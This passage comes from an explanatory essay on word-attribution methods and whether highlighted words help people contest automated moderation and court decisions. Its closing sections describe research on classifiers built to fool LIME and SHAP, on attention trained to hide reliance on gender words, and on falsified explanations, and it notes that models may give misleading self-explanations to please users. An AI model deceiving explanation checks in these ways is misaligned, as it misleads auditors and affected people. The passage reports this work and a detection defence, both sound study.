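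Jacovi and Goldberg's training on masked texts and Balkır and colleagues' gap-filling both answer this objection, but each has a drawback. Retraining is of little use to someone whose post a model has already flagged, because the retrained model may work differently. Filling the gaps leaves the model unchanged, but the score then depends on what the second model writes.

Jain and Wallace raised doubts about attention weights in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and those doubts have lasted. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues display attention weights in their own method but warn that the weights don't guarantee a causal account of how information reached the answer.

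Methods also disagree about the same real text. One of Delaunay's invented patients has been having a seizure for over five minutes and has very low blood pressure, and the note adds that a relative "insists" she be seen first. The model gave a 0.968 probability that she needed immediate care. Every method ranked "seizing" first, but they differed on other words:

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
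|---|---|---|---|
| "seizing" | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| "emergency" | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| "insists" | not in its top five | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Another patient might complain that pushy relatives get people seen sooner. That patient could cite the KernelSHAP score for "insists", and the hospital could reply with the LIME score. Both scores are small, and neither would be strong evidence without a direct test on the sentence about the relative.

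No method was best on every measure either. Leave-one-out did worst of the three in the deletion tests on sentence pairs, but it matched the planted medical warning signs best. About 55% of its top words fell in the right sentences, compared with 48% to 52% for LIME and KernelSHAP. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* cites an earlier study of ChatGPT in which no explanation method was clearly the most faithful and the methods disagreed considerably.

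### Checking highlights when the source of the answer is known

In addition to deletion tests, Sun and colleagues used cases in which they knew where an answer came from. They gave language models questions with passages that contradicted the answers the models would have given from memory. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken the word from the passage, so good attribution scores should rank that word near the top. In other cases the passage was irrelevant, or the model had two passages to choose from.

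The paper compares leave-one-out (which replaces the missing word with a padding symbol), integrated gradients, attention, and its own method, MechLight. MechLight selects the attention head that most favours the chosen answer over its rival and uses that head's weights as the scores. The tests covered five models and four datasets.

Sun and colleagues scored each method as 1 divided by the rank it gave the answer word, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for leave-one-out, while attention's average was 0.147. Even the best method typically ranked the copied answer word about third.

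Sun and colleagues also tested whether one could tell from a method's five highest scores if the model had used the passage or its memory. Leave-one-out removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%, while integrated gradients and attention each removed only about 9%. Integrated gradients were therefore a poor guide to whether the model had used the passage, although they were fairly good at finding the answer word. The weak results for integrated gradients and attention surprised Sun and colleagues because both methods had scored well on ordinary faithfulness tests. Elsewhere in the article, however, they take their results to support a link between faithfulness and usefulness.

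When the text contained two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to give higher scores to the later passage, while the two attention-based methods tended to give higher scores to the earlier one, even when the model had used the other passage. Sun and colleagues can't say how much of this is due to the models and how much to the methods.

They then read 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but none of the five top-scored words was the answer. In shorter passages, the top scores often fell on punctuation, words like "The", or stock openings. In longer ones, they fell on names and descriptions next to the answer. Some went to question words such as "Who". The models had at most 7 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, so these results don't give an error rate for moderation systems. Still, someone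 whose post was flagged has reason to test a marked name before basing a complaint on it, because the model may have used the word beside it.

A method may also have no suitable word to mark. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a model that learned to separate, without mistakes, texts containing the name "John" from texts in which a random word had replaced the name. For the texts without "John", layer-wise relevance propagation could score only the words that were present. The scores were flatter, and the highest averages seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replaced word. A display that always marks the top three words would mark three even when none is suitable.

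### Asking a language model for its own reasons

A platform that classifies posts with a language model can ask the model which words led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* found these words at least as faithful as the words people marked. The model's answers also read more like evidence than gradient-based scores, which the paper found often singled out formatting, such as the hidden marker at the start of a text, or source labels like "Reuters" and "CNN" in news articles.

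The experiment is of limited use to a complainant for two reasons. The researchers asked for reasons only when the model had classified the text correctly, but people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong. Also, the model's confidence dropped steeply only when the researchers masked the named words in order of their measured effect. It dropped less when they masked the same words in random order. A model's list may therefore include the important words without showing which ones they are.

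*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that asking for an explanation may change how the model decides, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to please the user or make things up. It also argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for such explanations. That last claim is too strong for word lists, at least in a dispute. If a model names "kill", anyone with access can delete the word and rerun the classification with the original prompt.

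Larger models seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change. Edits by larger models succeeded more often and were more likely to target words that people had marked as evidence. The study treats a successful edit as evidence about the model's behaviour, not a direct view of its reasoning.

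Developers can also train a model to report its reasons better. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with examples in which the model names the single word that an attribution method identified as most influential. No perfectly faithful examples exist, so the goal is explanations that are more faithful than the model's original ones. A model trained this way can pick up the attribution method's weaknesses, and a one-word answer can't show that "kill" and "slay" are interchangeable.

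Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether explanations help predict a model's later answers. They showed a second language model how the first model had answered a question about a passage, then asked it to predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exact predictions, across three models.

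| Explanation shown | Change in exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Top-scored word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Top-scored sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning depended little on which model was being predicted. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the task was to predict Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 points for the other models, so it helped partly by clarifying the passage. Given the result for single words, knowing that "kill" had the top score in one post may not help much in predicting how the classifier will treat the next.

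### Training for highlights that people find convincing

If highlights look odd, developers can train for better ones using texts in which people have marked the evidence. Whether the new highlights stay faithful to how the model makes its decisions depends on what the training changes.

Two developers could respond differently to a model that called the film review negative because of the word "Iran". The first could retrain the classifier until "Iran" has no effect and the decision depends mainly on "disappointed". The second could leave the classifier unchanged and train only the explainer to highlight the words a person would. Both explainers would then highlight "disappointed", but only the first developer's explanation would be accurate. A reader couldn't tell which was accurate from the highlights alone, but could find out by replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii", which would change only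 the second classifier's decision.

*Balancing Performance and Explanation Plausibility* (Resck, 2024) takes the first approach. It adds a second training goal that rewards the classifier for relying on the words people marked, and produces a range of classifiers that trade accuracy against plausibility to different degrees. Resck reports much more plausible explanations, with faithfulness preserved and little loss of accuracy. He acknowledges that making explanations plausible while keeping them faithful may require changing how the model reasons, which could reduce its performance.

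However, the explanation for an old decision has to come from the version of the classifier that made it. If the platform flagged a post in March and retrained the classifier in April, the April model's highlights may be sensible, but they don't show how the March model reached its decision.

Prompting can make explanations more plausible without any training. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a prompt that guided the model with a rationale produced smaller edits that matched human evidence more closely but were less faithful to the model's decisions.

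Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. They describe it as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, who may want to teach, assign blame or persuade, among other things. Someone affected by a decision wants to understand how the model reached it, not to be persuaded that it was right, so an explainer built to convince her conflicts with what she wants. The conflict is worst when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation then turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. For this reason they call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue".

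Their argument is strongest against the second developer, whose training hides the role of "Iran" and leaves the reviewer to argue about "disappointed". It is weaker against the first, who removed the bad reason. But training a model to match human marks is safe only if someone checks afterwards that the model no longer uses the old reason.

### What a disclosed score should state

A score of 0.40 for "kill" alone doesn't give the author enough to argue with. She first needs to know which method produced the score and what unit it uses, because different methods can give 0, 0.16 or 0.40 for the same word in the same classifier, and a change in log-odds isn't a change in probability.

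She also needs to know the baseline, meaning what replaced the missing words. The classifier that reacts to "kill" or "slay" scored 0.10 when both words were deleted. If it scored 0.30 when a mask symbol replaced them, each word's Shapley value would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

When a model chooses among more than two classes, the explanation depends on which alternative the chosen class is compared with. Eberle and colleagues calculate a contrastive score from the difference between the model's scores for the chosen class and a named alternative. Suppose "hospital" adds 2 points to the score for "nurse" and 2 to the score for "physician". The word strongly supports "nurse" when that class is considered alone, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "nurse" rather than "physician".

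The cut-off determines which words the author sees. "Kill" and "slay" tie at 0.40, so a platform that marks only one word has to break the tie, and the author should know that another word had the same score.

Finally, the platform should rerun any method that uses random samples and report whether the marked words stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that models of similar accuracy can produce substantially different explanations, which is another reason to name the model version. For the post "I will kill it tomorrow, I will slay", the disclosure could be short:

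| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Method | Shapley values for the threat score, from the model version that flagged the post |
| Baseline | Missing words deleted; an empty post scores 0.10 |
| Compared class | "Threat" against "no threat" |
| Cut-off | One word marked; "kill" and "slay" tied at 0.40, all others at 0 |
| Stability | All 256 versions run, so a rerun gives the same scores |

The author would learn from this that "slay" matters as much as the marked word, and could ask the platform to run the post through the model again without either word.

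## What affected people and reviewers do with highlighted words

If someone whose post was flagged, or the moderator handling their complaint, misreads the attribution scores, even accurate scores are of little use. Developers most often show these scores as a heat map, with a stronger background colour behind words that score higher. Readers have to judge from the colours how much each word mattered to the classifier.

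### How people read a heat map

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people judge a word's importance to a model from its colour. They showed 50 people, recruited online, 150 sentences each from English reviews, supposedly coloured to explain a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, and differently for each participant, so nobody could infer a word's importance from its length or meaning.

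Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. Longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area. Beyond eight letters the ratings fell again, and Schuff and colleagues leave the reason open. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mild ones, which suggests that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would have been to them. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session.

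In a heat map of the audition post, "kill" (+0.70) would be much darker than "tomorrow" (+0.10), so few readers would rank them in the wrong order. But readers would probably give "tomorrow" somewhat more weight than its score warrants, because it has eight letters, the length at which the distortion peaked. For "kill", the effects of length and meaning oppose each other, because the word is short but strongly negative. Readers are more likely to get the order wrong when two words have similar scores. The risk may be higher still with yes-or-no highlights, which these experiments didn't cover, because all the marked words look the same and readers can rank them only by length and meaning.

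People also judged colours relative to each other. One participant gave "Best" a rating of 2 because other words in the sentence had deeper shades of red. An author whose post contains one very darkly highlighted word may therefore underestimate the effect of the others, even if their combined effect was large.

Some participants' comments show how a misreading could spoil an objection. One person saw a full stop with a red background but rated it only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. A full stop that influenced the decision would be an excellent basis for a selected-word objection, and possibly a sign of the hidden codes that select-then-predict models can develop. A reader who expects the model to reason like a person will discount it. Another participant thought that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname, and gave it the lowest rating. Schuff and colleagues found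 that people treated very faint colours and apparently missing ones as different in kind, although the underlying scores are continuous. Someone who takes a missing colour to mean that a word had no effect may raise an omitted-word objection about a word that the model did use.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German, with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English, with 60 people and scores calculated by integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows which factors, apart from colour, had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

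| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | English Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time into the session | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank of the word's colour in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |
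| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only factor that had an effect in every experiment. The experiment with integrated gradients had about 3,000 ratings of ordinary heat maps, compared with 7,500 in the original, so it may have been too small to detect some of the weaker effects. A word's position in the sentence had an effect only in German, which is too little evidence to assume that it would mislead readers of a flagged English post.

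### Words that belong together

Jacovi and colleagues mainly studied whether the colour of one word changes how people read the word next to it. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw Shapley values for a real language model. In their example, "New York", an explanation scores each word separately, but readers take the two words as one name.

In the experiment with random colours, a dark first word made a moderately coloured second word seem more important when the two formed a phrase. If "New" was dark, for example, people overrated "York". Dark neighbours that were unrelated had the opposite effect, so in "York since", a dark "since" made "York" seem less important by comparison.

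The evidence for any particular pattern is weak. With random colours, two of the three significant effects were only just below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 (0.038 and 0.049). With Shapley values, the leak within a phrase came from the word on the right, not the left. Jacovi and colleagues present their study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, and it supports little more than that.

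The person who wrote the audition post still has a problem, because their defence depends on a phrase. "Kill it" means "perform very well" only as a pair, but the platform marked "kill" alone. Marking both words would make the idiom easier to notice. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the words people mark as reasons, cites a finding that people prefer snippets of several words to single words. It adds that few studies have looked at this. But a mark on "it" would be inaccurate, because that word contributed nothing to the toy score. The platform could mark the whole phrase and print each word's score underneath, which would show both the idiom and what the classifier did.

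### Whether a better display helps

Schuff and colleagues tested two fixes in their integrated-gradients experiment, in which 60 people each rated 50 sentences in each of three displays. One replaced the colours with a bar chart, so that long words no longer had a larger coloured area, and this removed the effect of word length. The other adjusted the colours using a statistical estimate of how far people overrate or underrate each word, and this reduced the drift in ratings over the session.

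Bars are better than corrected colours for a dispute. With corrected colours, two words that each raised the threat score by 0.10 could have different shades because one is longer. The average reader might get a more accurate impression, but a complainant who compared the shades closely would conclude that the classifier had treated the words differently. Schuff and colleagues also designed both repairs for problems of visual perception and practice, not for readers who replace the model's reasons with their own. A reader who can't believe that a full stop affected the score may not believe it when a bar chart shows it either.

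The colour scale can mislead people too. Jacovi and colleagues gave the full colour to the highest Shapley value in their data, 0.405, and used the same scale for every sentence, which keeps the sentences comparable. If a platform rescaled each post separately, the darkest word might have a score of 0.70 in one post and 0.05 in another, and the person who wrote the second post could devote her whole complaint to a word that barely mattered. Printing the scores would prevent this.

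### Whether marks help reviewers overrule a model

A moderator who opens the audition post has to decide whether the classifier was right. People sometimes accept wrong predictions (overreliance) or reject correct ones (underreliance). Researchers hope that explanations will reduce both mistakes, because people should be more likely to trust a correct prediction when the highlighted words make sense and to doubt a wrong one when they don't. This works only if the highlights look less sensible when the model is wrong.

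Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, looked for datasets suitable for testing whether explanations help people make decisions with AI. Of 53 datasets built for research on explanations, only 17 had realistic inputs, a practical use and a task that takes people some effort or that they do badly. Only four of those also involved more than a slight risk of harm and had no quality problems. Many of the datasets that failed had texts that were too short. Laptop reviews, for example, average 15 words, and people can judge them confidently without help.

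The audition post is even shorter. A moderator can read it in a few seconds, so the highlight on "kill" saves no time. The highlight is useful because it shows what the classifier reacted to, which the moderator can't learn by reading the post.

For their own experiment, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose non-disclosure agreements because they are long enough for help to be worthwhile. Participants acted as legal assistants and had up to seven minutes to decide whether a contract agreed with a statement, contradicted it or didn't discuss it. Depending on the version, they could also see the model's answer and its confidence, a gradient-based highlight, or the training examples that had most influenced the model.

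About 90% of the model's answers on the dataset were correct, but only 68.7% of its "contradicts" answers were. A reviewer should therefore be much more willing to overrule a "contradicts" answer than one indicating agreement.

Neither the highlights nor the training examples improved decisions when people already had the model's answer and its confidence. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues take this comparison from Bansal and colleagues (2021). It is demanding but fair, because a reviewer can already use a low confidence figure as a sign to look more closely, and a highlight is worth showing for this purpose only if it adds something. With or without explanations, the model's answers also didn't make people faster without making their work worse.

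A second experiment may help explain why the highlights failed. A separate program, called a deferral model, passed people only the cases that the main model would probably get wrong. To the researchers' surprise, the explanations in these cases pointed to the correct evidence. If the explanations were faithful, the model had found the right clause but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer who expects a mistaken model to highlight irrelevant text would see nothing wrong with such an explanation.

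A lawyer who reads a highlighted clause closely and sees that it contradicts the model's decision can use it to make a strong objection. Highlights may be more useful for arguing against a decision that someone already doubts than for finding which decisions to doubt.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues consider deferral promising because people would spend their time only on hard cases. But it carries a risk for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because a mistake that the deferral model classifies as easy never reaches a person unless somebody complains. The audition post scored far above the toy classifier's threshold, so a deferral model that relied on that margin would probably let the flag stand without human review.

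### Measuring whether people overrule the right decisions

It is hard to tell from someone's final decision whether a highlight influenced it. A moderator who agrees with a wrong flag may have trusted the classifier or misread the post in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), as described by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, address this by asking people to decide alone first and then again after seeing the model's prediction. They count how often people change a wrong answer after seeing a correct prediction, and how often people keep a right answer despite a wrong prediction.

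The person who wrote the audition post should care most about how often moderators keep a correct decision after seeing the model's output. Suppose nine out of ten moderators would clear her post on their own, but only six would still clear it after seeing the flag and the highlight on "kill". The explanation would then have hurt her, and a platform that recorded only the moderators' final decisions couldn't detect it.

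*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations intended to make parole decisions fairer, but it didn't use highlighted words. In the experiment, 48 people decided parole cases with advice from an AI system. They agreed with it 58.85% of the time without the explanations and 56.61% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). The experiment counted agreement whether or not the system was right, so even a large drop wouldn't have shown that people were overruling the system's mistakes.

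### Asking reviewers to mark the words themselves

Platforms could also ask reviewers to mark the words that led to their decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work by Kutlu and colleagues (2020) in which people who classified texts made fewer mistakes when they also had to give their reasons, apparently because they had to think harder about each text. Several studies of simple tasks found that marking words at most doubled the time needed, and that people became faster with practice.

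A moderator who had to mark what makes the audition post a threat would mark "kill" and might then notice the words after it. In some studies, people can also mark passages that count against the label, which here would record "at the audition" as evidence that the post isn't a threat. A second moderator could then respond to these marks, as annotators do in some studies where they treat each other's reasons as arguments. This evidence comes mostly from people who label data, and a moderator with hundreds of posts to review may mark the first alarming word and move on.

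The words reviewers mark wouldn't settle which reasons are correct. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, people often agree poorly about which words justify a label, although usually more than chance would predict. Their instructions also greatly affect how much they mark.

Experts disagree as well. In a legal classification task, Malik and colleagues (2021) could sort their annotators into those who reasoned holistically and those who gave the bare minimum. Suppose a program predicts that an appeal will fail and highlights one paragraph of the case. A lawyer who reasons holistically may object that the highlight omits half the argument, while a colleague who needs only the decisive point may find it adequate. They could still agree about the outcome, so one expert's complaint that a highlight is incomplete is weak evidence that the model was wrong. The evidence would be stronger if experts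 of both types had marked the omitted passage.

### Whether explanations discourage appeals

Most affected people get a decision, perhaps with an explanation, and have to choose whether to appeal without seeing a moderator's or a lawyer's notes. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest got no explanation. All answers were on a seven-point scale.

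| Explanation | Average intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

By contrast, participants trusted the process more when they had an explanation. Their confidence that it was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

None of this involved highlighted words, and intending to appeal an imaginary judgment is very different from actually appealing. But an account of the particular recommendation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and a general account of how the AI system works lowered it by 0.80, even though a general account gives a litigant almost nothing to check in her own case. So the participants can't have been put off mainly by examining the reasons for the decision and finding them sound. According to the researchers, explanations increased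 trust largely because people felt that the court respected them, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the effect on trust.

Some people would welcome this result because appeals cost money and cause stress, many fail, and a person who loses fairly is probably better off if she feels the court took her seriously. Whether the explanations did harm depends on who gave up on appealing, and an average doesn't show that.

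Suppose courts decide against 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and without an explanation 60% of the ten and 60% of the other 90 would appeal. If an explanation lowers both rates to 40%, the courts hear 20 fewer appeals but review only four of the wrong decisions instead of six. A more useful explanation would help people recognise whether their decision was wrong. Perhaps nine of the ten would then appeal, and only 20 of the other 90, so the courts would hear even fewer appeals and correct more mistakes. A study could measure this by giving some participants a wrong decision and others a right one, then comparing how many in each group want to appeal.

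The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people in the UK justice system were affected when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases. The evaluations it did find focus on the people who operate the tools, and rely on reports of time saved and satisfaction with the results. So we don't know whether real litigants in the UK appeal less when they get an explanation, or whether those who decide not to appeal would have won.

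### What affected people need in order to object

The Dublin participants had to imagine deciding alone, but *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found that people who contest a decision in practice tend to need others. Yurrita Semperena's interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals raised three themes: working with others to make sense of a decision, getting social support to contest it, and how responsibility is shared among the people involved. She concludes that the ability to contest a decision depends on people's dealings with officials and third parties as well as their own determination.

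People who help someone contest a decision also need to be able to use the word-level explanation. The person who wrote the audition post might ask a friend from the theatre to confirm that performers say "kill it" all the time, or ask an adviser whether the platform's rules cover figures of speech. Neither helper can do much with a highlight that appears once on the writer's screen and then disappears. They need a copy of the full post, the scores, and the name of someone at the platform who can answer questions.

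Yurrita Semperena also ran a large online experiment on how fair people consider automated decisions. Explanations and ways to appeal both made the process seem fairer, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. A further study did find a benefit from human involvement, though people's views of it depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Highlighted words don't show any of these things. Like the trust ratings from Dublin, these results measure how fair a process seems, so they can't show whether anyone got a wrong decision reversed.

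A highlight also leaves out the institution's reasons. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people see an automated system as acting on the intentions and values of the institution that uses it, and therefore want to know why they got an outcome as well as how the system produced it. From the mark on "kill", the author can roughly tell how the platform's classifier came to flag her post. She will also want to know why the platform lets one common verb outweigh everything else she wrote. No attribution method can answer that, because the answer lies in the platform's policy and in its choice of model and threshold. A moderator therefore can't resolve her selected-word objection by sending a more detailed heat map.

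### Contesting a toxicity score

The main example in *Provocation* (Mitra, 2021) is Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that the *New York Times* built into its system for moderating readers' comments. The service gave a high toxicity score to the phrase "I am a gay black woman" because its model had wrongly learned to associate words for race and sexual orientation with toxicity. If the explanation marked "gay" or "black", the commenter would have an unusually strong selected-word objection, but Mitra found no established way for her to raise it.

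Mitra suggests that designers start from four questions users ask when software does something unexpected. Answering each question about the audition post requires a different kind of evidence.

| Question | In the author's words | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | "Why did you flag my post?" | Attribution scores, with a deletion test on "kill" |
| Why not? | "Why didn't you flag that other post with 'kill' in it?" | Scores for both posts |
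| What if? | "What would happen without the word 'kill'?" | A new run on the edited post, which scores 0.10 |
| How to? | "How can I say this without a flag?" | A rewording that scores 0.50 or less |

Highlighted words partly answer the question "why", but not "how to", "what if" or "why not". "How to" questions are about recourse. "What if" questions help a complainant most, because they let her test her own objection instead of trusting the highlights. "Why not" questions lead to a complaint about unequal treatment, which she can't support from her own highlights, however accurate they are.

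These questions were a starting point for discussion at a workshop, and Mitra didn't test them on users. She also warns that a system with too many ways to object can distract people from the information they came for, and that people may use a chance to correct a system to feed it their own mistaken beliefs. She adds that on a news site, a change that satisfies the commenter also affects the moderator, the reporter who wrote the story and the editor who reviewed it.

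In moderation, someone who wants to post a real threat could also use "what if" tests to find a wording that escapes the flag. A platform could reduce this risk by letting authors request tests only on posts it has already flagged, having a moderator run them, and limiting how many each author gets. The person who wrote the audition post would need two tests, one without "kill" and one without "at the audition".

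## When the party being challenged supplies the explanation

The writer of the audition post has to rely on the platform for her two tests, even though it is the party she is complaining about. The platform also chose the classifier, the word-scoring method and its settings, and the number of words to highlight. She may give up if the highlight makes the flag look reasonable, but she can use it against the platform if it exposes a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use to challenge them.

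The platform has nothing to hide in the audition post, because the mark on "kill" is both plausible and roughly faithful. Suppose instead that someone posts "My gay choir will kill it tonight" in a forum for gay singers, and that the platform's new classifier has wrongly learned to treat "gay" as a sign of a threat.

| Part of the post | Contribution | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
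| "gay" | +0.35 | 0.45 |
| "kill" | +0.30 | 0.75 |

The other words contribute nothing and the threshold is still 0.50, so the post would not be flagged if either word were removed. A platform that marks only the top-scoring word should mark "gay", but it would much rather mark "kill".

### Whether any explanation is the right one

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a rejected applicant. Their argument against using post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings runs roughly as follows:

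1. The provider wants an explanation that nobody can use against it.
2. Many explanations of the same decision are defensible, because the result depends on the method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the data used for comparison.
3. Nothing about the model makes one of these explanations the correct one.
4. The provider can therefore pick the one that suits it, and an outsider can't show that the choice was wrong.

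Experiments on standard datasets about people's income, credit and health support the second step. Four methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and the same model. On a credit dataset, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, meaning changes to the person's details that would have reversed the decision. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could have quite different explanations even where they agreed. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with her own group instead of with everybody moved almost all of the importance from one feature to another.

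The same thing can happen to the choir post. In this toy classifier, a word's Shapley value is its contribution multiplied by the share of comparison posts that lack the word. Suppose 80% of the forum's posts contain "gay" and 10% contain "kill".

| Comparison | "gay" | "kill" | Word marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty post | 0.35 | 0.30 | "gay" |
| Other posts in the forum | 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | "kill" |

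Both rows are correct. The platform could even argue that the forum comparison is more informative, because it shows what distinguished this post from others in the forum.

The two parties' interests are rarely completely opposed. A platform that flags harmless posts, for example, annoys its users and wastes its moderators' time. Bordt and colleagues accept that a provider who expects to deal with people repeatedly has a reason to be truthful, but only if those people can test what it tells them. Getting ten explanations gives a user no more reason for trust than getting one if the user can't check any of them.

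The third step holds for the vague question of why the classifier flagged the post, but not for more exact questions. If someone asks what the score would be without "gay", the answer is 0.40 whichever method the platform prefers. Someone still has to choose the question, and it should be the person complaining. The differences between models also matter less in a dispute about a past decision, because only one model made that decision, although the platform chose that model too.

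Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. They admit that the examiner's tests may look much like explanation methods, but say it matters who designs and runs them. So they object to word scores only when they come from an interested party. They expect that much of their criticism does not apply to inherently interpretable models, but they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. A select-then-predict model offers little protection here, because its selector can hide the reason for a decision even if nobody intends it to.

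### Hiding a feature on purpose

So far the platform has only chosen among correct calculations. Researchers have also shown that a provider can build a model whose explanations are false.

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a decision by testing the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but used harmless features on inputs that looked artificial. The table shows how often this made something other than race or gender score highest in the explanation, for classifiers that used a single harmless feature on the artificial-looking inputs.

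| Dataset | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (6,172 defendants) | 100% | 84% |
| Violent crime (1,994 communities) | 100% | 100% |
| Credit (1,000 applicants) | 91% | 85% |

The introduction to their paper makes the stronger claim that the explanations didn't flag race or gender as important in any test case. The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased ones every time, but those built to fool KernelSHAP matched them in only 75% to 91% of cases. The data were tables of personal details, not texts. But text with words missing is often odd too, so there is no obvious reason why the same trick wouldn't work with a text classifier.

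In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies. Gender was a strong clue in this dataset, and they penalised the classifiers for giving attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". The average attention that a BERT classifier gave to these words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, but its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A version trained without the gender words reached only 95.0%, so the manipulated classifier was evidently still using them.

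Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each version of a smaller network. With the ordinary highlights, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated ones, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated those highlights almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Three people are too few to estimate how often readers would be fooled. The manipulated highlights still fell on sensible words such as "medicine", though, so a reader had little reason to be suspicious.

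The manipulation was less successful on film reviews with an unrelated sentence added, where it had to hide the classifier's use of the whole review. On this task, the smaller network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. It may therefore be easier to hide what a more capable model uses.

A provider can also falsify the explanation without changing the model. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes doing this by taking a truthful explanation and overstating, understating or omitting features, and notes that this is much simpler than the algorithms in other work. For the choir post, the platform would only have to move the mark from "gay" to "kill".

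### Detecting the deception

Which test works depends on how the explanation was manipulated. Attention weights did not show that Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers relied on gender words, but changing "Ms" to "Mr" throughout a biography and rerunning the classifier could still reveal their influence. Slack and colleagues' classifiers were designed to fool explanation methods that alter the input, so an edited text needs to read like a real one. For example, "My church choir will kill it tonight" is a better test than the same post with words deleted.

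*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a defence for auditors who can query a model but not look inside it. The auditor compares the model's decision on each altered input with its decisions on similar real cases, and treats mismatches as a sign that the model is behaving differently for the explainer. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this detected the deception and exposed the hidden features on real datasets, for both LIME and SHAP. Their method requires the auditor to collect her own set of real cases, however, and they assume that the dishonest organisation doesn't know when the audit takes place.

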